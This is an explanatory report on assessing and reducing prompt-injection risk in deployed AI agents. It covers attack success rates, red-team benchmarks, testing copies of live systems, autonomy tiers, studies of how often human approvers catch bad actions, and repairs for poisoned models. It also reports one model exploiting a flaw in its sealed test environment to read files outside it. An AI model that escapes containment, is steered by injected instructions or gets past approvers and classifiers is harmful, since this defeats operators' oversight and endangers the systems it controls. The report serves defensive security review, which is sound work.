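
If each attack attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and a better than even chance by the 139th. A success rate that sounds negligible can therefore be poor protection against somebody willing to spend an afternoon trying.

The formula also connects a test result to the yearly probabilities in a suitability test. With the distributor's invented numbers, letting the agent act alone is worse than well-checked approval if the yearly probability of a successful attack is above 5%. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, eleven attempts a year are enough to exceed that threshold, and at 8.5% a single attempt is enough. The success rate that makes a system too easy to attack therefore depends on how many serious attempts the operator expects each year, and on the highest yearly probability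 of a successful attack at which the system's autonomy is still acceptable.

However, real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, which can be compared with the formula:

| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, starting from 4.7% | 4.7% | 38.2% | 99.2% |
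| Measured for Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% |

The formula is close at ten attempts but greatly overestimates the attacker's success at a hundred. The most likely reason is that some scenarios are easier to attack than others. For example, if each attempt has a 1% chance of working in one scenario and no chance in another, the average rate is 0.5%, and the formula predicts success in 99% of cases after 1,000 attempts. But the attacker will almost certainly break the first scenario and never break the second, so the true figure is about 50%.

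The March competition shows the same pattern. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5, or about 320 for each of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the rates. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success and participants had spread their attempts evenly, they should have broken about 30 scenarios, but they broke 13. This is less reassuring than it seems, because an operator has one particular system and does not know whether it resembles the 13 scenarios that were broken. If it does, 0.5% is probably too low an estimate of the chance that an attempt succeeds.

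Attempts also depend on each other because attackers learn. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models they had beaten before. An attacker might need hundreds of attempts to find the first success, but after that the relevant success rate is closer to 50% than to 0.5%, including against other operators with the same setup. Changing vendor may not help much, since the attacks that beat Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models.

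Dependence can also work in the operator's favour. Somebody who notices the third strange field report can block the sender before the hundredth, and the formula does not account for this kind of monitoring.

### When the measured rate is zero

If p is zero, the formula gives zero for any number of attempts, but a test with no successes does not show that p is zero. By a common rule of thumb, after n independent attempts without a success, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). For the 129 browser scenarios in which no attack on Opus 5 succeeded, this upper limit is about 2.3%. To show that a rate is below 0.5%, a tester would need about 600 attempts in a row without a success.

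A measured success rate only covers attackers like the ones in the test. In June 2026 the software developer Willison (2026) discussed a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts on a live assistant had failed. By the rule of thumb, the true success rate of such attempts was probably below 0.05%. Willison accepted that better training seemed to make attacks much harder, but still advised against deploying any system in which a prompt injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

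Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers adapted to several defences and easily beat them, although those defences had reported attack success rates of 0%. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built on long business tasks, may be a newer example. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon and says it knows of no other benchmark that has produced any. Security companies have an interest in announcing such results, so this is weak evidence of how exposed Gemini's users are, but it is better evidence that a system that resists every attack in one benchmark may fail in another.

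### Why competition rates do not transfer

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn, not a forecast of real attacks. Participants saw the whole conversation before writing their text and knew which action they had to cause. The organisers also asked vendors to turn off the filters that normally screen a model's inputs and outputs. Someone attacking the distributor would have to guess how the agent words its orders, and would face whatever filters the distributor has.

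But "upper bound" is too strong if it suggests that no attacker could do better. OpenAI built an automated attacker called GPT-Red and ran it against GPT-5.1 on an internal copy of the same competition. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human participants. The participants were also competing for a total of $40,000, and control of a utility's repair crews might be worth more than that to an attacker.

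They also had only one turn, so they could not build up an attack over several exchanges. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested closed models for Cisco with both single prompts and longer conversations, and the two methods ranked the models differently. That work is about model safety more generally, but it suggests that an operator whose agent holds long conversations should be wary of single-turn rankings.

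How easily an attack succeeds can depend even more on the setting than on the model. In results VentureBeat compared from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards on. An operator who saw only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of using the model with a graphical interface.

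For these reasons, a published rate is most useful for choosing between models and spotting a very weak one, but it cannot replace a test of the operator's own system.

### Tests and scorecards

In a test, people attack a system and count the outcomes. A scorecard instead rates the system's features, such as how much untrusted material it reads, how much damage it could do and which defences its vendor describes. Both are useful, but a low score does not mean that the system failed a test, and the word "failed" in a headline about an agent could refer to either.

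The distributor's agent with access to the switches would do well in a test of its model and badly on a scorecard that counted possible damage, and both results would be correct. A vendor can also lose points on a scorecard for not publishing test results. A VentureBeat comparison of documents that developers had published by mid-2026 found no prompt-injection results for Google's Gemini 3 models, while Anthropic had results for four kinds of use. This is a fair criticism of Google's disclosure, but it does not show that Gemini 3 is easy to attack. When Dziemian and colleagues tested Gemini models with their collection of successful attacks, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

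A reviewer with many systems and little time can sensibly use a scorecard to decide which ones to test first. A scorecard is quick to complete, and it covers exposure and privileges, which a test of the model alone would miss. It should not be the only basis for declaring a system safe, because a defence listed in a vendor's documents may not work.

### Testing a live system

The distributor should normally attack a copy of its agent, because a successful test on the live one could cancel a real repair. The copy needs the same model version, instructions, tools and filters, since a difference in any of them could change the result. It also needs its own credentials and no route to the real systems. Ordinary isolation may not be enough to block that route. Anthropic reported in September that an outside tester had seen Claude Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in the sealed environment meant to contain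 it and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

In the copy, the agent should have privileges equivalent to its real ones, but over dummy accounts and invented work orders. If testers remove a permission because it seems too dangerous to test, they have probably removed the one they most needed to test.

The testers then need a list of the places where an outsider could put text. When Gray Swan tested Beam with Shade, its automated attacker, it used only places that any malicious person could reasonably reach and that had room for a message of any length. For the distributor, a contractor's attachment would qualify, but a field that only a supervisor can edit would not, unless the operator is also worried about insiders.

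Attackers in the test should be able to see what failed and try again. The Beam results show how much this matters. Shade could make up to 200 attempts on each scenario, and individual attempts at prompt injection rarely succeeded, but it still found a working attack in most scenarios. A test with one fixed message would have told the operator only about the message. (Gray Swan trained the attacker against Claude models, so its results are less suitable for comparing one model with another.)

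A good test report would therefore give both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The first helps estimate the risk from casual attackers, and the second the risk from a determined one. The report should count harmful actions whether or not the agent admitted to them, and record how often the agent still did its job, so that the operator does not mistake a useless agent for a secure one. Testers should also run each attack several times. The competition's organisers mostly had to test each attack only once, and they concede that this can give unreliable results.

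If people are supposed to approve the agent's actions, the test should include them. The distributor's choice between letting the agent act with approval and limiting it to advice depended on whether supervisors would catch a false order, and an attack on the model alone cannot measure that.

The operator should repeat the test after any change to the model or its instructions, tools, privileges or data sources. With little effort, the operator can also check for unannounced changes to a hosted model by running the same small set of attacks every week or so. That set will gradually become a poor measure of security as attackers find new methods, so the full tests will need new attacks.

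Attack tests do not replace checking the model's origin and the logs. The distributor also has to estimate for itself how many people will try to attack the system, and should check whether its decision would change if that number were ten times higher.

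## Autonomy: lowering what a system may do on its own

If a review finds that a system is too vulnerable for its current level of autonomy, the operator can make it harder to attack or let it do less on its own. Reducing autonomy is often quicker, because the operator can add an approval step without waiting for the vendor to improve the model. But an approval step helps only if approvers notice bad actions, and studies published in 2026 suggest that they often don't.

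### Autonomy, capability and privileges

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. By this definition, changing an agent's autonomy doesn't require changing its model. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a program that can use only a calculator has high autonomy if it works through calculations all day with nobody watching.

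They also separate autonomy from what they call agency, which depends largely on the tools an agent can use and is close to the idea of privileges. The risk depends on both. An agent that moves meetings around one person's calendar without asking can do little harm. An agent that prepares bank transfers and waits for a person to click approve has less autonomy, but one careless click could send the money to a criminal. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* that, judged by its actions alone, a fully autonomous agent that can only read is less risky than an assistant that drafts wire transfers for one-click approval.

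Access to sensitive data can considerably raise the risk of a read-only agent. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance of May 2026, mentions a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings instead of only those of the person asking. Requiring approval before that bot moves a meeting would not stop it from leaking the chief executive's diary. A reviewer should therefore record autonomy and privileges separately, since removing a permission may reduce the risk more than adding an approval step.

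### Scales of autonomy

In the middle of the spectrum in Comiter's Belfer Center report, AI assists the people who control a process but does not replace them, so a successful attack should not have its full effect. Nearly every system with any human involvement falls in this middle part, so the spectrum is too coarse for deciding on a small reduction in autonomy.

Comiter points to self-driving vehicles for a finer scale. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) has six levels, starting at Level 0 (no driving automation). Level 1 is driver assistance, such as adaptive cruise control. Comiter incorrectly describes the levels as running from Level 1 (no AI use) to Level 5 (full AI use), so a regulator who copied that numbering might exempt Level 1 systems from review as if they had no automation.

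The SAE levels also measure how much of the driving a system performs, not how much AI it contains. Automatic emergency braking and hazard warnings do not count towards the level, even if they rely on AI. The standard assigns a level to the function in use rather than to the whole vehicle, and this approach does transfer well to other systems. For example, an agent could answer questions on its own but need approval for payments.

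*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, distinguishes scales based on an agent's task performance, on the agent's role and on the user's role. A scale based on performance is of little use for reducing autonomy, because adding an approval step does not change how well the agent performs. Feng and colleagues base theirs on the user, who can have five roles:

- Operator: the user plans the work, and the agent helps on request. (This is the person at the keyboard, not the organisation that runs the system.)
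- Collaborator: the user and the agent share the planning and the work, and the user can take over at any time.
- Consultant: the agent leads, and asks the user for advice and preferences.
- Approver: the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action.
- Observer: the user can watch the agent and switch it off in an emergency, but cannot otherwise intervene.

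*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these roles for rating agents that organisations build for themselves. It traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote undersea work.

Hsu, a former acting head of the agency that supervises US national banks, and colleagues propose five tiers of autonomy. A T0 system can only read and suggest. At T1, a person starts each action. At T2, the agent carries out a task of several steps, but a person approves every material action. At T3, it handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. At T4, nobody approves its actions as they happen, and software blocks anything outside fixed limits. If nobody has specified a system's limits or fallback, it is graded U, for unprofiled. The institution must remedy this, suspend the agent's work or document that it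 accepts a high risk.

### Which scale fits a running system

| Scale | Levels | What determines the level |
|---|---|---|
| Belfer Center | Full use, limited use with oversight, no use | The answers to the suitability test |
| SAE International | 0 to 5 | The roles that the design gives to driver and system |
| Feng and colleagues | Five user roles | How much the design involves the user |
| Hsu and colleagues | T0 to T4, or U | The configuration, checked against what people do |

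The last column matters most for a system already in service. Under the SAE standard, a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on still counts as the driver. That may be a sensible way to assign duties, but it could mislead a security reviewer, because an attacker benefits from the inattention regardless of who was supposed to be watching.

Hsu and colleagues take the opposite approach. To qualify for T2, an agent needs an approval log showing that reviewers take time over their decisions, sometimes edit a proposal and sometimes reject one. If reviewers approve everything by reflex, the agent is at T3, even though its settings require approval. Hsu and colleagues also suggest testing reviewers with planted errors, as the distributor could with false work orders, and intercepting those errors before they take effect.

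Feng and colleagues suggest a different test, called assisted evaluation. The tester first lets the agent attempt a set of tasks alone, then increases the user's involvement until the agent succeeds often enough. The least involvement that suffices determines the agent's level. This is informative, but it measures how much autonomy an agent can manage rather than how much its operator allows. An agent that succeeds alone would be at the highest level even if its operator makes it ask before every action, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that autonomy and capability are separate.

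The tiers from Hsu and colleagues therefore seem the better measure of a running system's current level of autonomy, while the five roles help an operator think of alternatives. However, the tiers come from a working draft for the financial sector, and nobody has yet established how fast or uniform approvals must be to count as reflexive. Hsu and colleagues also want safeguards against employers using the planted errors to punish staff.

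### What the six agencies recommend

In their joint guidance, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Many agents already in service would presumably fail this test. The agencies also explain how to control high-impact actions, which would be unnecessary if they expected everyone to comply.

The agencies recommend extending autonomy in stages. An operator might start an agent in a sealed test environment or with a restricted set of actions, then allow it more independence as staff come to understand its limits. If the agent fails, the operator can move it back a stage. The agencies also advise developers to test agents at several levels of autonomy. This helps prepare for a reduction, since an agent never tested at a lower level may fail there in new ways.

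Several recommendations concern permissions. An agent should have only the privileges its task requires, and should receive credentials for high-impact actions only when it needs them. Software should check authorisation at every request, not only at start-up, because an attacker can exploit an old "allow" decision. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges. Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval, because an attacker who controlled the agent could make it conclude that none did.

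The agencies also want protocols that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a simple version of this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a mode in which a classifier, rather than the user, checks each action. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

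The guidance does not specify how unexpected the behaviour must be, or who may restore the permissions afterwards, so an operator has to decide both in advance. A trigger that is too sensitive would invite the false-alarm attack that Comiter describes, in which false alarms lead people to switch the safeguard off.

### Lowering autonomy by one level

Suppose an agent pays suppliers' invoices on its own, and a review concludes that a person should approve the payments. Changing one setting is unlikely to be enough. The reduction involves roughly these steps:

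1. The reviewer establishes from the logs what the agent now does alone, since the written policy may be out of date.
2. Staff sort its actions by impact and by how hard they are to reverse. Paying a new account might need approval, while reading an invoice might not.
3. The operator removes the credential that releases money. The agent can then only put proposed payments in a queue, and separate software pays them once a person has approved. Instructing the model to ask first would be weaker, because a hidden instruction in an invoice could override it.
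4. The software ties each approval to one amount and one account. If either changes afterwards, it asks again.
5. The operator cancels saved permissions, payments in progress and any authority the agent has passed to other agents. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, so old exceptions may be common.
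6. The approvers get enough time and information. At 33 seconds each, 500 requests a day would take one person more than four and a half hours.
7. The reviewer plants false payments and counts how many the approvers stop. The operator decides beforehand what result would require a further reduction, and what would allow the agent to act alone again.

The last step tests an assumption behind the whole exercise, that a person who sees a bad action will refuse it.

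### How often people catch a bad action

| Study | Task | Bad actions or defects caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers, one dangerous command each | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me* | 36 programmers, hidden defects in an agent's code | 39% |
| Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers, 120 unsafe requests | 45% |
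| Hossain and colleagues, clearest prompt | 20 volunteers, 120 unsafe requests | 76% |

Anthropic told its testers that they were taking part in a coding study, but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Most testers approved it. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was about to make its automatic mode the default. The testers were also working on somebody else's code in a test environment, where they had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than people protecting their own company's bank account.

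Dissanayake and colleagues gave programmers a coding agent that sometimes produced code with a defect the standard checks did not reveal. The programmers knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they resolved just 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. An approver's confidence is therefore poor evidence that the approval was sound. Better Python programmers caught more defects, but experience with agents made no measurable difference to how many were caught.

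Hossain and colleagues studied a type of attack that is especially hard to detect from an approval prompt. In their example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are legitimate, so the request looks harmless. Participants approved 55% of unsafe requests when shown a short description of the action, and 24% when shown a statement connecting the request to the earlier steps and the user's original restriction.

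With the better prompts, the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and participants approved 86% of legitimate requests instead of 92%. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, far more than an approver would see at work, which may have kept participants alert. The groups were also small. A full chronological log did almost as well as the clearest prompt, and the difference could be due to chance.

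If people catch a share *c* of attacks, approval reduces the yearly probability of a successful attack from *p* to *p*(1 − *c*). They would have to catch 90% to reduce it tenfold, which no group in these studies did. The electricity distributor's fall from 10% to 2% assumed that supervisors would catch 80%. If they caught only 13.6%, the probability would still be 8.6%, and the distributor would be better off letting the agent act alone, since it would be paying for approvals that prevented few attacks.

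Supervision can still help. In experiments in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents that operated websites with manipulative designs. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising, mainly because they often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But they also missed actions while switching between the agent's written plan and the screen. People seem to be better at noticing something odd than at finding fault with something that looks normal, so they may miss an attack by someone competent enough to make it look normal.

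### Fatigue

Approvers also miss more dangerous commands as a session goes on. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of them early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The 5% rate is probably more relevant to an agent that asks for approval all day. In normal use, people approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This is weak evidence on its own, since most of the commands were presumably safe, but it is consistent with the experiment.

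A visible failure may restore people's attention only briefly. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and over the whole experiment participants caught hidden defects about equally often before and after a visible failure. Still, an operator should not expect one alarming incident to keep its approvers careful for a month.

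Many users respond to constant prompts by avoiding them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the action. For example, a prompt may show the command to run a script but not what the script would do.

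*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safeguard that refers five actions a day to a human with one that refers five hundred. Each unnecessary request uses up some of the reviewer's limited attention, so the second safeguard may be less safe than it looks. An attacker can exploit this by flooding the reviewer with harmless requests before the harmful one. An operator who requires approval for more and more actions may therefore make the system easier to attack.

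### Approval only for irreversible actions

Operators could ask for approval only when an action is hard to undo. The six agencies recommend approval for such actions and for high-impact ones. This approach might require few interruptions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an earlier Anthropic study in which only a tiny fraction of agents' actions, such as sending messages to outsiders, were irreversible. If one action in a hundred needs approval, the person with 500 requests a day would have five, and could spend several minutes on each.

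Some indirect evidence suggests that people pay more attention to less routine decisions. Users of Claude Code rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. However, they may have rejected plans because they preferred a different design, not because they found a danger. Users also review a plan before most of the work is done, when the agent may not yet have read the document that contains an attack. Approving plans protects against such an attack only if software then prevents the agent from departing from the plan.

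The reply is right about fatigue, but that is only part of the problem. Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Approvers would also let through the invoice file that Hossain and colleagues describe, unless they could see where its contents came from. Fewer requests would give them time to check, but the approval prompt must also show the information they need. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most products show only the raw command on a single line.

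More information can also have a drawback. Hossain and colleagues cite work reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), in which an interface helped people find errors faster but also increased their false confidence.

Somebody also has to decide which actions are irreversible or risky, and people disagree about this. Reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity* agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Some actions are reversible only if somebody notices in time. For example, an agent can reopen a cancelled repair order, but only before the equipment fails. Reading a confidential file may also lead to a leak that nobody can undo, even though the reading itself changes nothing.

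### Software as the first approver

Letting software check most actions also spares people's attention. In Anthropic's experiment, its classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers stopped only six of those it let through, so the two together would have caught about 90%. This result does not show how well people would do if they saw only the few requests the software found doubtful, which is probably how an operator would want to use reviewers.

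In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time when the model had full access and 5.8% of the time with an automatic reviewer. None of 720 attempts on three Claude models succeeded with auto mode on. But those models also resisted almost every attack with it off, so it is hard to judge from this result how much the classifier added.

A classifier does not get tired, but it can make the same mistake every time, and an attacker can search for its weak points. When the testing organisation Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's classifier with synthetic cases, the classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The reviewer should therefore test the classifier too, as another AI system. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to working infrastructure.

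An operator that must keep a vulnerable agent running could combine these measures. Software would block actions the agent never needs to take and check the rest, while people would review a small number of hard-to-reverse actions, along with the history needed to judge them. There is better evidence for each measure than for the combination, so the operator should test whether its reviewers catch planted errors.

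### When people follow nearly all the advice

Limiting a system to advice protects less when staff almost always accept that advice. This looks like the safest setting short of switching the system off, because the system has no credentials and a person makes each decision. But if a bank's software recommends which suspicious payments to stop, and staff accept 99 recommendations in 100, an attacker who can manipulate the recommendations can control most of the decisions, even though the system is nominally at T0.

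*Defining AI Agents* notes that people may rely too much on an agent even at the lowest autonomy level. Hsu and colleagues reclassify an agent when people approve its actions by reflex, and it seems reasonable to do the same when people accept its advice by reflex. A high acceptance rate is not enough to show that this is happening, because if 99% of the recommendations are right, staff who think carefully about each one should still accept about 99%.

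The reviewer needs to know how often staff follow wrong recommendations, and can measure this by planting some. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance each year of making the system produce a harmful recommendation. If staff follow 95% of harmful recommendations, the yearly chance that one takes effect is 9.5%, almost as high as if the system acted alone. If staff follow 30%, the chance falls to 3%.

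Even when staff follow the system's advice without question, the arrangement is somewhat safer than full autonomy. An attacker can only get staff to do what they are able and willing to do, and people work more slowly than software, which limits how many bad decisions they can make before somebody notices. The bank could reduce the advice's influence by asking staff to record their own view of a payment before they see the recommendation. Dissanayake and colleagues mention earlier research on such measures, which make people think about a problem before or while they receive help from AI. These measures take time, so a bank would probably apply them only to a sample of payments.

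If staff still follow most of the planted errors, the operator cannot reduce autonomy further without turning the system off. The operator can narrow the questions on which the system gives advice, or restrict who can supply the material it reads. Otherwise, the operator has to repair or suspend the system.

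## Repair: what a patch can and cannot fix

Under Comiter's retroactive clause, operators update a system that fails its review and, in certain cases, keep it offline until the updates are complete. This assumes that some update will make the system safe enough to use again. That assumption usually holds for ordinary software bugs, but it is much less likely to hold for flaws in what a model has learned, because nobody can find the faulty part and replace it.

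Some repairs are patches, which are changes to software, a model or a configuration intended to remove a known flaw. Others are compensating controls, which leave the flaw in place but make it harder to exploit or less harmful. Operators should record which kind they have applied. If they list a new filter as a patch, someone may later remove an approval step, believing the flaw is gone.

### Bugs and bad configurations

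Suppose a bug in the program that opens attachments lets an attacker run code on the electricity distributor's server. The program's developer corrects the faulty lines and the distributor installs the new version, which takes some staff time and may require a short interruption. To check the repair, a tester repeats the original attack, which should now fail every time, and confirms that the program still opens normal attachments.

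Attackers target the ordinary software around AI models. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists known exploitation of agents, workflow automation, tools for building models, and AI gateways, which route requests to models. A reviewer who looks only for attacks on the model could miss a vulnerability that a routine update would fix.

A patch does not remove an attacker who is already inside. US federal guidance calls for agencies to preserve evidence before patching the most urgent flaws, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, a law firm's summary. The contents of a computer's memory come first because they disappear when it loses power. For an AI agent, the evidence should also include what it read and what it did.

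A configuration is bad when the operator has set up the software unsafely, even though the software works as its developers intended. For example, the distributor's agent might have credentials for the switches on power lines. The distributor can cancel those credentials the same day without waiting for a vendor, but this also stops any legitimate work that depended on them, which the distributor may not discover until it stops. To check the repair, a tester tries to operate a switch from the agent's account and sees whether the control system rejects the command. Because the rejection does not depend on the model's behaviour, a few such tests are better evidence than hundreds of failed attempts to trick the model.

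### Manipulated inputs

When a car's software misreads a stop sign with tape on it, no single line of code causes the error. The developer can retrain the model on examples of altered signs or add a filter for suspicious inputs. Retraining needs new data, computing time and a full round of tests, and it can make the model less accurate on ordinary signs. An operator that rents its model from a vendor may be unable to retrain it.

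Retraining also reduces the weakness without removing it. In the working draft *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, the security engineer Rescorla (2026) contrasts trained models with ordinary software, which is mostly predictable because programmers wrote its rules. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will do with a new input, even one very similar to its training examples. A model trained to handle tape in a hundred positions may still fail when the tape is somewhere else.

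The tester therefore has to measure how much the attack success rate has fallen, which can take many attempts. Detecting a fall from 20% to 10% takes about 200 attempts on each version of the model, and detecting a fall from 4% to 2% takes about 1,100 on each. These figures assume independent attempts, 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. Attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so in practice the tester needs more of them, spread over many scenarios. The test should also include attacks that the developer did not use in retraining, or it will show only whether the model resists the attacks it was retrained on.

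An incomplete repair can still change the decision. In the distributor's invented example, the agent acting alone faced a 10% yearly chance of a successful attack and had a net value of −1.0m. If retraining reduces that chance to 6%, the net value rises to 1.0m, so letting the agent act alone is better than switching it off. But the repair also makes the agent safer under human approval, which is worth 1.9m if supervisors catch 80% of attacks and so remains the better choice. Acting alone becomes the best option only if the yearly chance falls below 3.75%. The distributor could therefore bring the agent back after a partial repair, but with less autonomy.

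### Prompt injection

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's NCSC, advised developers not to hope for a fix that would eliminate prompt injection. The advice compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that a less privileged user tricks into acting on their behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but language models are, in David C's words, "inherently confusable", so operators can only reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

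Added filters stop many attacks, but a determined attacker can often find wording that the filters miss. The NCSC advice puts more weight on ordinary software that restricts the model's actions regardless of what the model has read. It recommends that when a model processes material from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

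With this restriction, the distributor's agent could do only what the contractor may do when it reads a contractor's report. It could add a job to the queue but not cancel an urgent repair. A tester can check the restriction by trying the forbidden action, as with a changed permission. However, the agent could no longer do some of the work the distributor bought it for, because a planner would now have to handle genuine reports that a repair is unnecessary.

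Monitoring can also help. An attacker will probably need several tries to get an attack right, so David C suggests looking for the model's failed attempts to use its tools, which may be early signs of an attack.

Later statements are similar. In May 2026, joint guidance from six agencies still advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. In July, Rescorla wrote that nobody knows how to secure agents completely, and that the best current practice is to assume the model will misbehave and limit the damage it can do. AI developers report large improvements, but most of their published failure rates remain above zero.

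These results do not refute the NCSC's argument, which is about whether developers can rule out an attack, not how often attacks succeed. A model with no boundary between data and instructions could still learn to ignore nearly every malicious instruction. That may be good enough for an agent that sorts invoices. But if an agent controls power switches and an attacker can keep trying, a low success rate is little help, so the operator also needs a limit outside the model on what the agent can do.

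### A poisoned model

If an attacker has poisoned a model, the quickest repair is to return to an earlier version. This works only if the earlier version predates the poisoning, and the operator may not know when the poisoning happened. Going back also restores any weaknesses that later versions had fixed.

The alternative is to remove the corrupted data and train again. The owner of the face-recognition lock that opens for Bob could check the pictures of Alice and retrain in an afternoon. For a large language model, however, Rescorla puts the cost of initial training in the tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, while fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with a much smaller dataset, is relatively cheap. An operator whose own fine-tuning data was corrupted can therefore start again from the original model, but one that suspects the original model has to rely on the developer or switch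 to a different model. Further fine-tuning on clean data may not remove the hidden behaviour.

It is hard to tell whether this repair has worked. Without the trigger, a poisoned model could look the same in tests before and after a failed repair. Testers who have the trigger can try it on the new version, but the attacker may have planted others. The best evidence is a record of where the model and its data came from, along with a check that the installed file is the one the developer released. This evidence is indirect, so a cautious operator would also reduce the model's privileges.

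### Testing again after an update

Programmers who change one function in ordinary software can often work out which other parts depend on it and test those, but retraining a model can change its behaviour on any task, including ones nobody meant to affect. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, did well in Anthropic's prompt-injection tests but was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some cases.

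The new tests should cover the whole system, because the operator may have adjusted the filters and instructions to suit the old model's behavior. They should include the attack that prompted the repair, new attacks, and the agent's normal work. Until the tests are complete, the operator should keep the old version available, preferably with fewer privileges, in case the new one is worse.

Thoroughly testing a new model against attacks might take weeks, while attackers may exploit a bug in the surrounding software within days. Where possible, the operator should install the software patch after a short check and leave the model unchanged. If a vendor supplies the patch and a new model in a single update, the operator could install it immediately but require human approval for the agent's actions until the model has passed its tests.

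### Updates the operator does not control

A vendor that hosts the model can repair a weakness for every customer at once, which is an advantage over software that thousands of operators have to update themselves. But the vendor can change the model without asking, or retire the version that the operator tested. The operator then cannot return to the earlier version, because it never had a copy.

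Some vendors let customers stay on a fixed version for a time, which lets the operator test the next version before switching but delays any improvements in it. The operator can also ask for a contract that requires notice of changes. Neither measure protects against a change the vendor does not announce, so the operator still needs to run its own small set of test attacks regularly and have a fallback in case one succeeds against the new version.

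Automatic updates can also carry an attack, because someone who tampers with a vendor's release can reach every customer who installs it. Waiting a few days to install updates might protect an operator, but it would also leave known flaws open for longer. It seems reasonable to delay routine updates but immediately install those that fix flaws attackers are already exploiting.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download the model, run it on their own computers and train it further. If the developer later finds a serious weakness, it can publish a corrected version and warn people, but it cannot change or delete the copies they already have, and it may not know who has them. Someone may also have fine-tuned the model and released it under another name, so an operator could be running the flawed model without realising that the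 warning applies to it.

Operators of a downloaded model can at least decide when it changes. They can keep the exact version they tested, return to it after a bad update, and make some repairs themselves, such as adding a short policy like the one that made a static attack on Inkling 1T fail almost every time in Reflection's tests. But each operator has to learn of the weakness and apply the repair, and some never will.

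### The patching backlog

Operators have to fit these repairs in among many others. Each publicly known software vulnerability normally gets an identification number, called a CVE ID. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 of them for 2026 by the afternoon of 13 November. A separate count found 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

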